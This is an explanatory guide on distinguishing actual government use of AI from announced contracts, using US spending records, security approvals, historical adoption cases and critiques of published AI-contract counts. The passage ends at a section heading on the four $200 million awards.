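# How to tell real government use of AI from announced contracts

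## From announcement to routine use: the stages and the terms

Government adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means that public agencies acquire AI systems and use them in their work. US agencies have used such systems to compare travelers' faces at airports, find possible military targets in imagery, help detect seizures in veterans and answer employees' questions through chatbots. Most of the technology comes from private companies, so adoption usually starts with a contract, and the contracts make news. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, reported deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers both sets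 of deals in its review *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

A contract shows that a buyer and a seller have agreed on terms, but not whether the agency's staff ever use the system. Forecasters usually want to know about operational use, which means routine use of a system by staff in an agency's work, outside a test or pilot. Evidence of operational use is scattered across spending records, security approvals, budget documents, agency inventories, user counts, staffing changes, incidents and audits. The United States publishes the most such material, so most of the cases are American.

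### The stages

A system typically passes through eight stages. Real systems skip some of them or take them out of order, and some stop partway.

| Stage | Who decides | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press offices of the agency or vendor | Press release; for larger defense awards, the Pentagon's daily list |
| Award with a ceiling | Contracting officer | Entry in federal contract databases |
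| First obligation | Contracting officer, within the money Congress has provided | Amount obligated, and later the amount paid |
| Security approval | A senior official of the agency that will run the system | Listing in a public catalog, for many cloud services |
| Pilot | The office running the project | Often only press reports |
| Deployment | Agency leadership | Inventory entry (civil agencies); launch notice |
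| Routine use | The staff themselves | User counts, if someone releases them |
| Dependence | Nobody in particular | Indirect traces, such as a budget line or trouble with removal |

The early stages are mostly about money, and press reports often mix up the amounts. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend, and it commits the government to little or nothing. USAspending, the government's public spending database, lists a similar figure called the "potential award amount". A $10 million base contract with three option years at $1 million each has a potential amount of $13 million, even if the agency never takes up the options. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay, and an outlay is money it has actually paid. Agencies can cancel or shrink an obligation, so some committed money never reaches the vendor.

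Large gaps between a contract's ceiling and its first obligation are common. The Department of War (a second name given to the Defense Department in 2025) lists one day's Pentagon awards in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). They include a Navy contract for aircraft research and testing worth about $467 million, with nothing obligated at signing, and a $200 million OpenAI agreement, with just under $2 million obligated. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), many of the Pentagon's big technology contracts guarantee only a small share of the headline figure, and the rest depends on options that the department may never exercise.

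Publicity rules make this worse. *205.303 Announcement of contract awards*, a Pentagon procurement rule, requires officials to announce awards above $9 million (the Department of War's website gives the threshold as $7.5 million). When a contract lets the department place orders over time, officials announce the estimated full value at the start and do not announce later orders until the total passes that estimate. Until then, a reader of the daily list sees the estimate but not the orders that would show whether anyone is buying.

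The Pentagon often uses an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible deal outside normal procurement rules, for prototypes. The July 2025 agreements with the AI companies were OTAs. A successful prototype can lead to a production award, but nobody knows how often. The Pentagon obligated over $16 billion through prototype OTAs in fiscal year 2024, and GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon did not systematically track the standard production contracts that resulted from them.

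The next stage is security approval. An authority to operate (ATO) is an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a given system in a given setting. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from NIST, the federal standards institute, describes a senior official explicitly accepting that risk. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to get this approval before deploying AI they have bought.

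FedRAMP is the US program that assesses the security of cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the result. It lists the services in a public Marketplace, but a listing does not replace the ATO. Under draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May, each agency must still complete its own authorization before it uses a cloud service. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization" too, but now calls it a "certification" to avoid confusing the two, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Neither approval shows that staff use the service. The policy that FedRAMP reproduces on its website provides for temporary authorizations of up to twelve months so that agencies can try a service out.

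Some systems never get past the trial stage, though a count of AI contracts would include them. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid a vendor to develop SoKat, a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. The department retired it in January 2023 without putting it into production, because officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost.

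At deployment, the system opens to its intended users. For civil agencies, the main record is the AI use case inventory, a yearly public list where they report their uses of AI and the stage each has reached. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory, so outsiders need other sources to follow the progress of GenAI.mil, the general chatbot and agent platform it opened in December 2025.

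No official signs a document when use of an AI tool becomes routine. Whether it is routine depends on whether employees keep using the tool from day to day. Agencies and vendors hold the data that would show this, and they mostly choose when to release it.

Dependence is even harder to see. The technical term is integration, meaning operational use that an agency could not drop without disrupting its work. One sign is a program of record, a defense program with its own place in the budget plan, a responsible office and formal requirements. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that status for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US combatant commands use to combine military data and support targeting. Difficulty in removing a system is better evidence that an agency already relies on it, because a budget line shows only that officials expect to. After the Pentagon fell out with the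 AI company Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily turn on other models in its classified systems. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes his remarks in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Systems do not always move through these stages in order or in one direction. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) chose to keep using a vendor for another twelve months to assess disaster damage from aerial images, but by February 2026, officials told GAO that the effort had ended.

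### Access, use and integration

Headlines tend to conflate access, use and integration. Access means staff may use a system, use means they do, and integration means the work now relies on it.

For example, a hypothetical Permits Office with 10,000 employees buys a chatbot for all of them. Access is 100 percent on launch day, and the agency will probably announce that figure in its press release. Six months later, 4,000 people have tried the chatbot at least once and 1,500 use it every week, mostly to tidy up emails. Use is then 15 percent, or 40 percent if the agency counts everyone who ever logged in. Meanwhile, a team of 40 has rebuilt its handling of new applications around the chatbot, which checks each form for missing documents and drafts the reply. If the vendor switched the chatbot off, most of the weekly users would go back to writing their own emails, but the team of 40 would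 have a backlog within days.

So 0.4 percent of the staff depend on the chatbot. But if every application the office receives goes through that team, the agency is deeply integrated when measured by work instead of headcount. That dependence would barely show up in a survey of its employees. A tool can also have thousands of regular users and still be easy to drop.

Some government buyers plan for the difference between having access to AI and using it. GSA's USAi platform gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies. GSA officials told GAO they were pursuing pricing based on usage rather than licenses because they did not expect most employees to use the platform extensively.

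The assimilation gap is a related gap that opens earlier and is counted in organizations instead of staff. It is the number of organizations that have acquired a technology minus the number that have deployed it. If 80 of 100 agencies have bought a chatbot and 30 have deployed it, the gap is 50 agencies. A forecaster who knows only how many agencies have bought the chatbot will badly overestimate how many have deployed it, and even the deployment count doesn't show whether anyone in those 30 agencies uses it.

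### Four tests for a signal

Contract awards and budget requests record what officials plan to do, while a count of weekly users measures use directly. An authority to operate (ATO) falls between the two. It shows that a system has been approved to run, which goes further than a signed contract, but an approved system can still go unused.

Forecasters would most like to rely on signals that appear before a system is in use, but these tend to be weak because so much can still go wrong. Signals that appear after use begins are stronger, though they can be out of date by the time they are published. For example, GAO's review of AI purchases ran from October 2024 to April 2026, and FEMA had retired two of the 13 systems in the sample before the review came out.

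*Can officials or vendors inflate it?* Vendors want large contracts to show investors, and officials want to look modern. A high contract ceiling helps both and commits them to little. User counts depend on the definition of a user, so the Permits Office could truthfully report either 4,000 or 1,500. Outlays are harder to inflate because the government has to spend the money, although an agency can pay for licenses that nobody uses.

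*Which agencies does it miss?* The inventories leave out the Defense Department, whose AI activities GAO had to study from a classified list of more than 200. USAspending omits some sensitive awards. Coverage can also get worse over time. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees the Maven Smart System, became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). It then redesigned its website, which now names only its two top officials (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The new name follows a September executive order that requires all federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official reports, websites and job titles. Anyone who tracks adoption by searching documents for "artificial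 intelligence" will now undercount it because the term has changed.

### From signals to forecasts

A signal can do poorly on some of these tests and still carry information. The likelihood ratio expresses how much: it is how many times more probable a signal is if a system is in real use than if it is not. Suppose that 90 of every 100 systems in real use have an ATO, against 45 of every 100 that are not in use. The ratio is 2, so news of an ATO doubles the odds of real use, for example from 1 to 4 (a 20 percent chance) to 1 to 2 (33 percent). By the same logic, if agencies put out a press release for nearly every contract, whether or not anyone later uses the system, the release has a ratio close to 1 and should barely move an estimate. (Combining several signals takes more care, because they often share a cause.)

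Forecasters use announced contracts to estimate how fast AI is spreading through the state. The four agreements of July 2025 have a combined spending limit of $800 million. A forecaster who treats that limit as spending, and spending as use, will overestimate how many officials work with AI, how much work agencies have handed over to it and how hard a government would find it to break with a supplier. The same mistake distorts estimates of growth. If spending limits double in a year while use rises by a tenth, a trend fitted to the limits will soon greatly overstate use.

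Official statistics can introduce the same kind of error. The federal chief information officer reported that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, a figure that GAO repeats. It comes from a summary of the 2024 use case inventory, so it presumably measures growth in the number of entries, and a single entry can be a tool for five people or for fifty thousand.

Government use of AI can grow while the count of AI contracts stays flat, because a chatbot can arrive inside software that an agency bought for another purpose, as happened at GSA. A forecaster therefore can't estimate use by reducing every contract figure by a fixed fraction.

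## What earlier technologies show about the gap between buying and using

Purchases have misled forecasters before. In the late 1980s, companies rushed to buy computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which help programmers design, document and partly write software. According to INPUT's market research report *CASE* (1992), the technology then struggled to gain the acceptance that the early response had suggested.

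*How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) collects scattered figures on how much buyers used computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. In one study it cites, 70 percent of CASE tools and techniques had no users a year after their introduction, 25 percent had users in only one group, and 5 percent were widely used, though not to capacity. One organization left 80 to 90 percent of its CASE packages idle.

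### Measuring the gap

Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, developed a way to measure this pattern. They compared CASE with two other software technologies: relational databases, which store data in linked tables, and fourth-generation languages, which let programmers ask for a result without spelling out each step. For each technology, they drew one curve for the cumulative number of organizations that had acquired it over time and another for the number that had deployed it. They based their measure of the assimilation gap on the distance between the two curves over the whole period.

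They also developed tests for whether two technologies' gaps really differ and whether a given gap is large enough to matter. CASE had a very large gap, while relational databases and fourth-generation languages had more moderate but still statistically significant ones. Relational databases later became standard almost everywhere, so a gap doesn't mean a technology will fail.

Suppose that the 80 purchases and 30 deployments in the earlier example of 100 agencies built up over four years.

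| Year | Agencies that have bought it | Agencies that have deployed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| 3 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The table's purchase column adds up to 220 agency-years of ownership, and its deployment column adds up to 60 agency-years of deployment. So for 160 of the 220 agency-years, or about 73 percent, agencies owned the chatbot but had not deployed it. The delay was roughly two years, since purchases reached 20 agencies in year 1 and deployments reached 20 in year 3.

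A forecaster who saw both columns would still need deployment counts from later years to tell whether the 50 agencies that had bought the chatbot but not deployed it were slow or had given up. If deployments climb to 70 by year 7, most of the gap was delay, and if they stall at 35, most of it was waste.

Even the deployment curve can overstate how much a technology is used. Swanson, in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*, complains that this line of research stops at deployment and largely neglects what people do with a system afterward. In his account, staff first experiment with a new tool, and it becomes routine only once they stop paying attention to it. Fichman and Kemerer's definition can accommodate this later stage, because in principle it applies to any two events in a technology's adoption. For government chatbots, the gap between deployment and routine use is probably the more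 useful one to measure, since a launch can give a whole workforce access in a day.

### Why organizations buy what they don't deploy

Fichman and Kemerer name two characteristics that can open a gap, separately or together: knowledge barriers and increasing returns to adoption.

A technology has a knowledge barrier when using it takes know-how that buyers can't purchase with it. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (1997), starts from the suggestion that many organizations will put off adoption until this barrier is lower. They propose that the organizations that go ahead anyway have less to learn, for example because their staff already have related skills. But a manager may sign a contract without knowing how much the staff have to learn, and then the deployment stalls.

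Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools show how buyers can end up not using what they bought. Kemerer describes a learning curve in which the first projects with a new tool go worse than projects with the old method. Estimates of how long it took to get back to the old level ranged from about six months to more than two years. One trade publication advised buyers to expect half their normal productivity for six months, their normal level for the next six, and gains only after that. Buyers who expected immediate gains might drop the tool before it improved their productivity.

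Increasing returns mean that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more organizations adopt it. Trained staff become easier to hire, for instance, and other companies build compatible products. This gives vendors a reason to sell hard early on, to make their product look like the coming standard, and gives cautious buyers a reason to get a copy and then wait to see who else joins. As a result, organizations buy the technology earlier, but knowledge barriers still delay its deployment.

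Mithani and Ravichandran (2010), in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*, argue that the gap should widen and then shrink. At first, many organizations buy because others are buying. Later, know-how spreads from successful users to everyone else, so new buyers deploy sooner and some of the early imitators finally get their systems working. They expect the gap to peak later for complex technologies and sooner for those with an obvious advantage over what came before. They tested the idea in a simulation, so it still needed evidence from real organizations. (The hospital figures below provide some.)

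Fashion can also drive purchases. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, notes that an innovation can attract attention and buyers out of all proportion to its eventual benefits. Researchers have mostly identified passing fashions in hindsight. Some technologies also fail at first and succeed later. The first handheld digital organizers failed in the early 1990s, but the second generation succeeded about a decade later.

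### Theories of slow and uneven uptake

The assimilation gap describes a population of buyers over a few years. Other scholars have tried to explain why important technologies can take decades to change how people work, and why some organizations make that change long before others.

The best-known case is factory electrification, which the economist Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power station in New York in 1882. By about 1900, only 3 percent of US homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures in the newsletter essay *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*. David put the halfway mark about two decades later.

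The delay came from factory buildings designed for steam power. One big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines around the shafts, often over several floors. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved a little. The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which let engineers lay out a factory in the order of the work. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still ran. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting surge in US manufacturing productivity to the years after World War I. An agency that adds a chatbot without changing its approval process is in much the same position as an owner who replaced the steam engine with one electric motor but left the factory's layout unchanged.

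The main objection is that one historical analogy can't supply a timetable. The economist Jack Triplett pointed out in 1999 that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices ever did, so there was little reason to expect the same pattern. David himself was cautious. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, stresses that the path from one technological regime to the next depends on chance and earlier choices.

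In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt an innovation, militaries need money and what he calls organizational capital, meaning an organization's capacity to change how it works. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and only a handful of navies mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't take it up. Horowitz explains this by saying they already had settled ways of fighting. On this theory, the price of an AI contract is a poor guide to whether a military will use the product, because the organizational requirement is often harder to meet.

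But organizational capital is hard to observe in advance. Horowitz estimates it from an organization's age, its spending on experimentation and how broadly it defines its main task. These are sensible proxies, but an analyst who already knows which militaries adapted can easily interpret the proxies to fit the outcome.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, compares countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, brings most of its benefits when it spreads across the whole economy, and that this spread depends on a wide base of people with ordinary engineering skills. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but Ding says the United States pulled ahead economically because its many mechanical engineers spread machine tools through one industry after another. A forecaster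 who accepts this argument would look less at which government has the best model and more at how many government offices have someone who can fit a model into their work.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and the countries he compares differed in many ways besides engineering education. His theory also covers national economies over decades, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether a given agency will be using a given system next year.

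"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this reasoning to AI. It separates inventing a method from making useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt the products and adapt to them. In slides of the same title, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model as an invention, a legal research tool built on it as an innovation, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers as diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where errors are dangerous, because institutions there have good reasons to test a system thoroughly before relying on it. Errors are dangerous in much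 of defense and a good deal of civil government.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but replies that this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in 2025 that professionals in cautious fields such as medicine had already begun using chatbots without waiting for their institutions.

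The two sides are partly talking about different things. Alexander and his colleagues have a strong case on use, since a doctor can use AI on a phone without going through the hospital's procurement office. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case on integration, because one doctor using AI privately doesn't change how the hospital runs.

### Federal cloud computing

Cloud computing is the closest federal precedent for a technology the White House ordered agencies to adopt. In December 2010, the federal chief information officer, Vivek Kundra, announced a "Cloud First" policy. Each agency had three months to choose three services to move to the cloud, a year to move one of them, and 18 months to move the other two. A strategy published in February 2011 estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could move to the cloud.

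GAO reviewed cloud computing at seven agencies in 2012 and again in 2014. Its second review, *Cloud Computing*, reported that the number of cloud services they used had risen from 21 to 101. But their reported cloud spending had grown only from $307 million to $529 million, and the cloud's share of their IT budgets from 1 percent to 2 percent. The agencies hadn't yet considered the cloud for about two-thirds of their IT investments.

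The number of services grew almost fivefold while spending grew about 70 percent, so average spending per service fell from roughly $15 million to $5 million. Agencies were mostly adding small services and leaving their big systems where they were. Anyone relying on the policy's deadlines or the number of services would have expected much faster change than was under way. The budget share was the better early signal, although it can understate use when a cloud service costs less than the system it replaces.

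Cloud First got the direction right, and agencies kept moving to the cloud. In 2019 the White House replaced it with "Cloud Smart", which put more weight on security, purchasing and staff skills. Those are mostly knowledge barriers, and the official strategy took more than eight years to center on them.

### Electronic health records

US hospitals adopted electronic health records much faster, and they had an unusual incentive. The HITECH Act of February 2009 offered them federal payments for "meaningful use" of certified record systems, so a hospital couldn't collect by signing a contract for software it didn't use. Payments began in 2011, and from 2015 Medicare cut its rates for hospitals that hadn't complied.

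In a 2016 data brief from the federal health IT office, JaWanna Henry and colleagues reported both the share of hospitals that possessed a certified system, which required only a legal agreement with a vendor, and the share that had adopted at least a basic system. A basic system had to provide ten functions, such as medication lists and doctors' notes, in at least one clinical unit.

| Year | Possessed a certified system | Had adopted a basic system | Gap (percentage points) |
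|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 72% | 28% | 44 |
| 2012 | 85% | 44% | 41 |
| 2013 | 94% | 59% | 35 |
| 2014 | 97% | 76% | 21 |
| 2015 | 96% | 84% | 12 |

This assimilation gap was closing. Its size is approximate because "certified" and "basic" systems had different required features. Counting vendor agreements would have overstated adoption by a factor of about 2.6 in 2011, but hardly at all by 2015. The share with an agreement in 2011 was roughly the same as the share with a working basic system in 2014, so the typical delay was around three years. The shrinking gap also fits the second half of the curve that Mithani and Ravichandran predicted.

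But shared know-how probably wasn't the main cause. In a 2017 *Health Affairs* paper, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that weren't. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The rule tying money to use was the early signal that deserved the most weight.

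The government's own hospitals took longer. In July 2015 the Defense Department chose a team led by Leidos to supply a new record system, MHS GENESIS, under a contract worth up to $4.3 billion. Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State began using it in February 2017, about a year and a half later. In April 2018 the Pentagon's operational test office judged the system neither effective nor suitable for use, after staff at the first sites completed only 56 percent of 197 test tasks. The department paused the rollout to make changes, then resumed it and finished it across its hospitals and clinics in March 2024.

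The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) bought the same core product from Cerner in May 2018, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The first VA hospital to use it, in Spokane, began in October 2020. Four more followed in 2022, and in April 2023 the department halted further rollouts to fix problems with the system. A hospital near Chicago that the VA runs jointly with the Defense Department began using it in March 2024. By then, almost six years after the award, six of about 170 VA medical centers were using the system.

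Two departments bought the same software, and one finished installing it while the other had barely started. The list of sites that had gone live showed this accurately, but contract size and spending did not. VA paid out billions of dollars while the number of working sites stayed in single digits.

Reports of trouble were more ambiguous. The Pentagon's test report was right about delay, but readers who took it to mean the system would fail were wrong. In 2022, VA's inspector general reported that the Spokane system had sent more than 11,000 clinical orders to a queue that staff didn't know about, and that the department had linked the problem to harm to 149 patients. That result was terrible, but it also proved that clinicians were using the system for real care.

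### Licenses nobody used

Agencies sometimes buy software they never use. In 2014 the Internal Revenue Service bought subscriptions to a cloud email and office system for $12 million over two years and never deployed it. *Review of the Enterprise E-mail System Acquisition* (2016), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that officials hadn't first checked whether the software would work on the agency's network. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2023 that the agency had spent about $15 million on Oracle licenses it didn't use.

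When GAO reviewed 24 major agencies in 2014, only two had a comprehensive inventory of their software licenses. Congress passed a law in 2016 requiring agencies to keep one. But in January 2024, GAO reported that none of the nine agencies it reviewed had fully worked out whether it was buying too many or too few of its most widely used licenses.

Even payment records were misleading in this case. The IRS paid for its email system, so an analyst who treated outlays as evidence of use would have been wrong. The useful evidence was in the agency's own deployment records, which outsiders learned about only from an audit after the money had been spent.

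A count of idle licenses can mislead in the other direction. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that the housing department held 35,855 licenses for three ServiceNow products and used 84. Vendors often sell licenses in bundles or count them by device, so a count like this is weak evidence of how much money an agency wasted or how many employees had no use for the software.

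### How long it takes, and why chatbots may be faster

| Case | Start | First routine use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Law passed February 2009 | Some hospitals already had them | Half of hospitals by about 2013, 84% by 2015 |
| Defense health records | Award July 2015 | About 1.5 years | About 8.5 years |
| VA health records | Award May 2018 | About 2.5 years | 6 of about 170 centers after almost 6 years |
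| Federal cloud, seven agencies | Policy announced December 2010 | Small services within about 1.5 years | 2% of IT budgets by 2014 |
| IRS cloud email | Purchase 2014 | Never | Never |

These cases suggest that a large system replacing an old one takes one and a half to two and a half years to go from award to routine use at the first site. Wide use took roughly four to nine years, where it came at all. Tools that require new skills seem to succeed early less often. In the CASE figures, about 30 percent of the tools had any users after a year, and 5 percent had many.

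These ranges are rough because they come from only a few cases, measured in different ways, and auditors write more about large, troubled projects than about small ones that worked. The ranges also leave out failed defense prototypes, which are a separate problem. Still, nearly all of this history is evidence against forecasting that an agency will rebuild its work around a new system within a year of the award.

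AI chatbots could well come into use faster than these earlier technologies did. A chatbot runs in a browser on the computers employees already have, so an agency doesn't have to install equipment site by site as the health record projects did. Many employees have also already learned to use one at home. In a 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported that 39 percent of US adults under 65 were using generative AI by August of that year, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

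Neither of Fichman and Kemerer's two causes applies strongly to general chatbots. Employees need little knowledge to draft an email with a chatbot, and it works just as well if no other agency has one. Their theory therefore implies a small gap between buying a general chatbot and deploying it, and GenAI.mil's rapid early growth in users is consistent with that.

The same reasoning leads to a very different answer for an AI system that helps decide benefit claims or choose targets. Such a system is more like a hospital records system than a chatbot, even if it comes from the same company as the chatbot, because staff have to learn when to trust it, managers have to redesign the steps around it, and someone has to connect it to old databases.

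Fast uptake can also be shallow. Bick and his colleagues estimated that workers used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure as a reason to doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast once you account for how much people use it. Shallow use is also easier to reverse. Fichman observes that organizations usually face heavy switching costs once they have deployed information technology, and expects the innovations with the highest switching costs to last longest. A hospital that keeps electronic records, for example, can't easily go back to paper.

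## Spending records: ceilings, obligations and payments

The IRS paid for an email system it never deployed, and VA paid billions for a records system that few of its hospitals were using. Although spending doesn't prove use, most estimates of government AI adoption start from spending data, because the US government publishes it award by award, with dates and dollar amounts. Some entries in those records are much better evidence of use than others.

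### How to read an award

Suppose the Permits Office, the hypothetical agency from earlier, signs a five-year contract for its chatbot with a ceiling of $50 million. The office can place orders as needs arise, and its first order is for $2 million. The vendor does $1.5 million of work, the office pays the bill, and officials cancel the remaining $500,000 through a modification, a formal change to an award. A year later the office orders another $4 million of work, of which it has so far paid $1 million.

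The office has obligated $5.5 million (the two orders minus the cancellation) and paid out $2.5 million, while the press release would give the contract's value as $50 million. The second order is the most informative entry, because by then the office had a year's experience with the chatbot and chose to buy twice as much.

| Entry | What it records | Where USAspending shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Base award | The original contract | The award's own page |
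| Modification | A later change, such as added money or a new end date | The award's transaction history |
| Task or delivery order | One purchase under a contract that allows many | A separate page, linked from the parent contract |
| Ceiling | The most the agency may spend | "Potential award amount" |
| Obligation | Money legally committed so far | "Obligated amount" |
| Outlay | Money paid so far | "Outlayed amount", often blank for older awards |

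The ninth character of a Pentagon award number shows what kind of award it is. A "C" marks an ordinary contract, a "D" a contract that allows repeated orders, an "F" one of those orders and a "9" an other transaction agreement (OTA).

For almost any award, readers can compare the share of the money obligated with the share of the time elapsed. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal award data, lists an Army order from January 2026 for a year of Palantir's Maven Smart System, at up to $3,220,374. By early May the Army had obligated about $1.1 million, or 34 percent, with 27 percent of the year gone, so it was committing money at about the pace the order implied. The Pentagon holds back its contract data for 90 days, so the latest figures are always a few months old.

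### What the databases miss

USAspending leaves out many of the awards that matter most for military AI. OTAs don't appear there because they fall outside normal procurement rules, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, an article in an independent newsletter. An older federal database, FPDS, did list them, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting the main FPDS website to SAM.gov, where readers need an account to see the records.

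Spending records can also miss subcontracts. Prime contractors have to report only their direct subcontracts, and a software license that a contractor spreads across many customers often doesn't count as one. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model of its kind available in the military's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir. Any payment for that use would have gone to Palantir first, so a search for Anthropic's name could easily miss it.

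The subcontract data isn't fully reliable either. Poulson writes that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into official databases and reported the flaw to GSA's inspector general. Some years earlier, someone entered a fake $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to itself.

AI can also reach an agency under another product's name, like the chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software, or through another organization. GAO found that the Air Force supported the development of its chatbot NIPRGPT through an agreement with the Wright Brothers Institute, a nonprofit, so someone searching for payments to AI companies wouldn't find that money.

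### Counting contracts that mention AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published three counts of federal AI contracts. Its researchers took contract data from the company Leadership Connect and kept every contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description.

This method picks up some contracts that may have nothing to do with AI. In the first article, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the company with the most contracts was AI Solutions, which had 56 with NASA alone. AI Solutions is a spaceflight engineering company, so the search may have matched its name rather than its work. The method also misses contracts that involve AI. The government's description of the Army's Palantir order is just "Maven Smart System (MSS)", which contains neither search term.

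The second count comes from Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, and the third from Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. The table uses the periods and totals from the third article. The last column shows the money obligated divided by the potential value.

| Article | Period | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
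|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Between the first batch and the third, potential value grew about 260-fold and obligations about 28-fold. A forecaster who uses potential value will therefore estimate growth about nine times as high as one who uses obligations. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value in the third batch, so the totals provide almost no information about civil agencies.

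Agencies have had less time to obligate money on newer contracts, so the falling share doesn't by itself show that they are announcing more contracts they don't intend to use. If agencies signed the third batch at an even pace, the contracts were about 15 months old on average when the period ended. At a steady rate of spending, agencies would by then have obligated about a quarter of a five-year ceiling, or about an eighth of a ten-year one. They had actually obligated 8 percent, which is below both, so the contracts' age probably explains much of the gap but not all of it.

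A few very large contracts can also lower the share. Denford and colleagues report that a small number of companies hold much of the value, and that the largest part of it is in contracts priced order by order. One agreement with a $10 billion ceiling and no orders yet would make up more than a tenth of the $91.8 billion.

Part of the gap may only reflect how contracts are recorded and counted. When a contract allows repeated orders, the parent contract's record lists the ceiling and the orders' records list the spending. If only the parent's description mentions AI, a word search counts the ceiling and misses the spending. Several vendors may also share one ceiling, so adding up their records can count it several times.

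In the second batch, the gap came mostly from medium-sized contracts. Larson and colleagues found 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each, none of which had any money obligated. Those ceilings total about $4.1 billion, or 91 percent of the batch's potential value. The researchers suspected that officials had set the ceilings at the highest amount they could sign for and would fund the contracts later. They also took these contracts as a sign that the government was moving from experimenting with AI to implementing it, but contracts with no money obligated are weak evidence of that. In 2026, Denford and his colleagues concluded that the government was still experimenting with AI.

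The series' own numbers are also inconsistent. The first article counts 663 contracts and more than $1 billion in spending, while the later ones give 472 contracts and $261 million for roughly the same period. The 2024 article counts 657 Defense Department contracts but only 489 new contracts across the whole government. The 657 is probably a running total that includes the 254 from the first batch. If the dollar figures are also running totals, agencies had obligated about $414 million of $4.2 billion on the new contracts, or 10 percent instead of 15.

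The $675 million is hard to reconcile with the unfunded contracts under either reading. Without them, only about $420 million of potential value remains, and agencies can't normally obligate more than a contract's ceiling. The series is good evidence that the Pentagon's AI commitments have grown enormously, but its percentages are too rough to show how much those commitments led to actual use.

### The four $200 million awards

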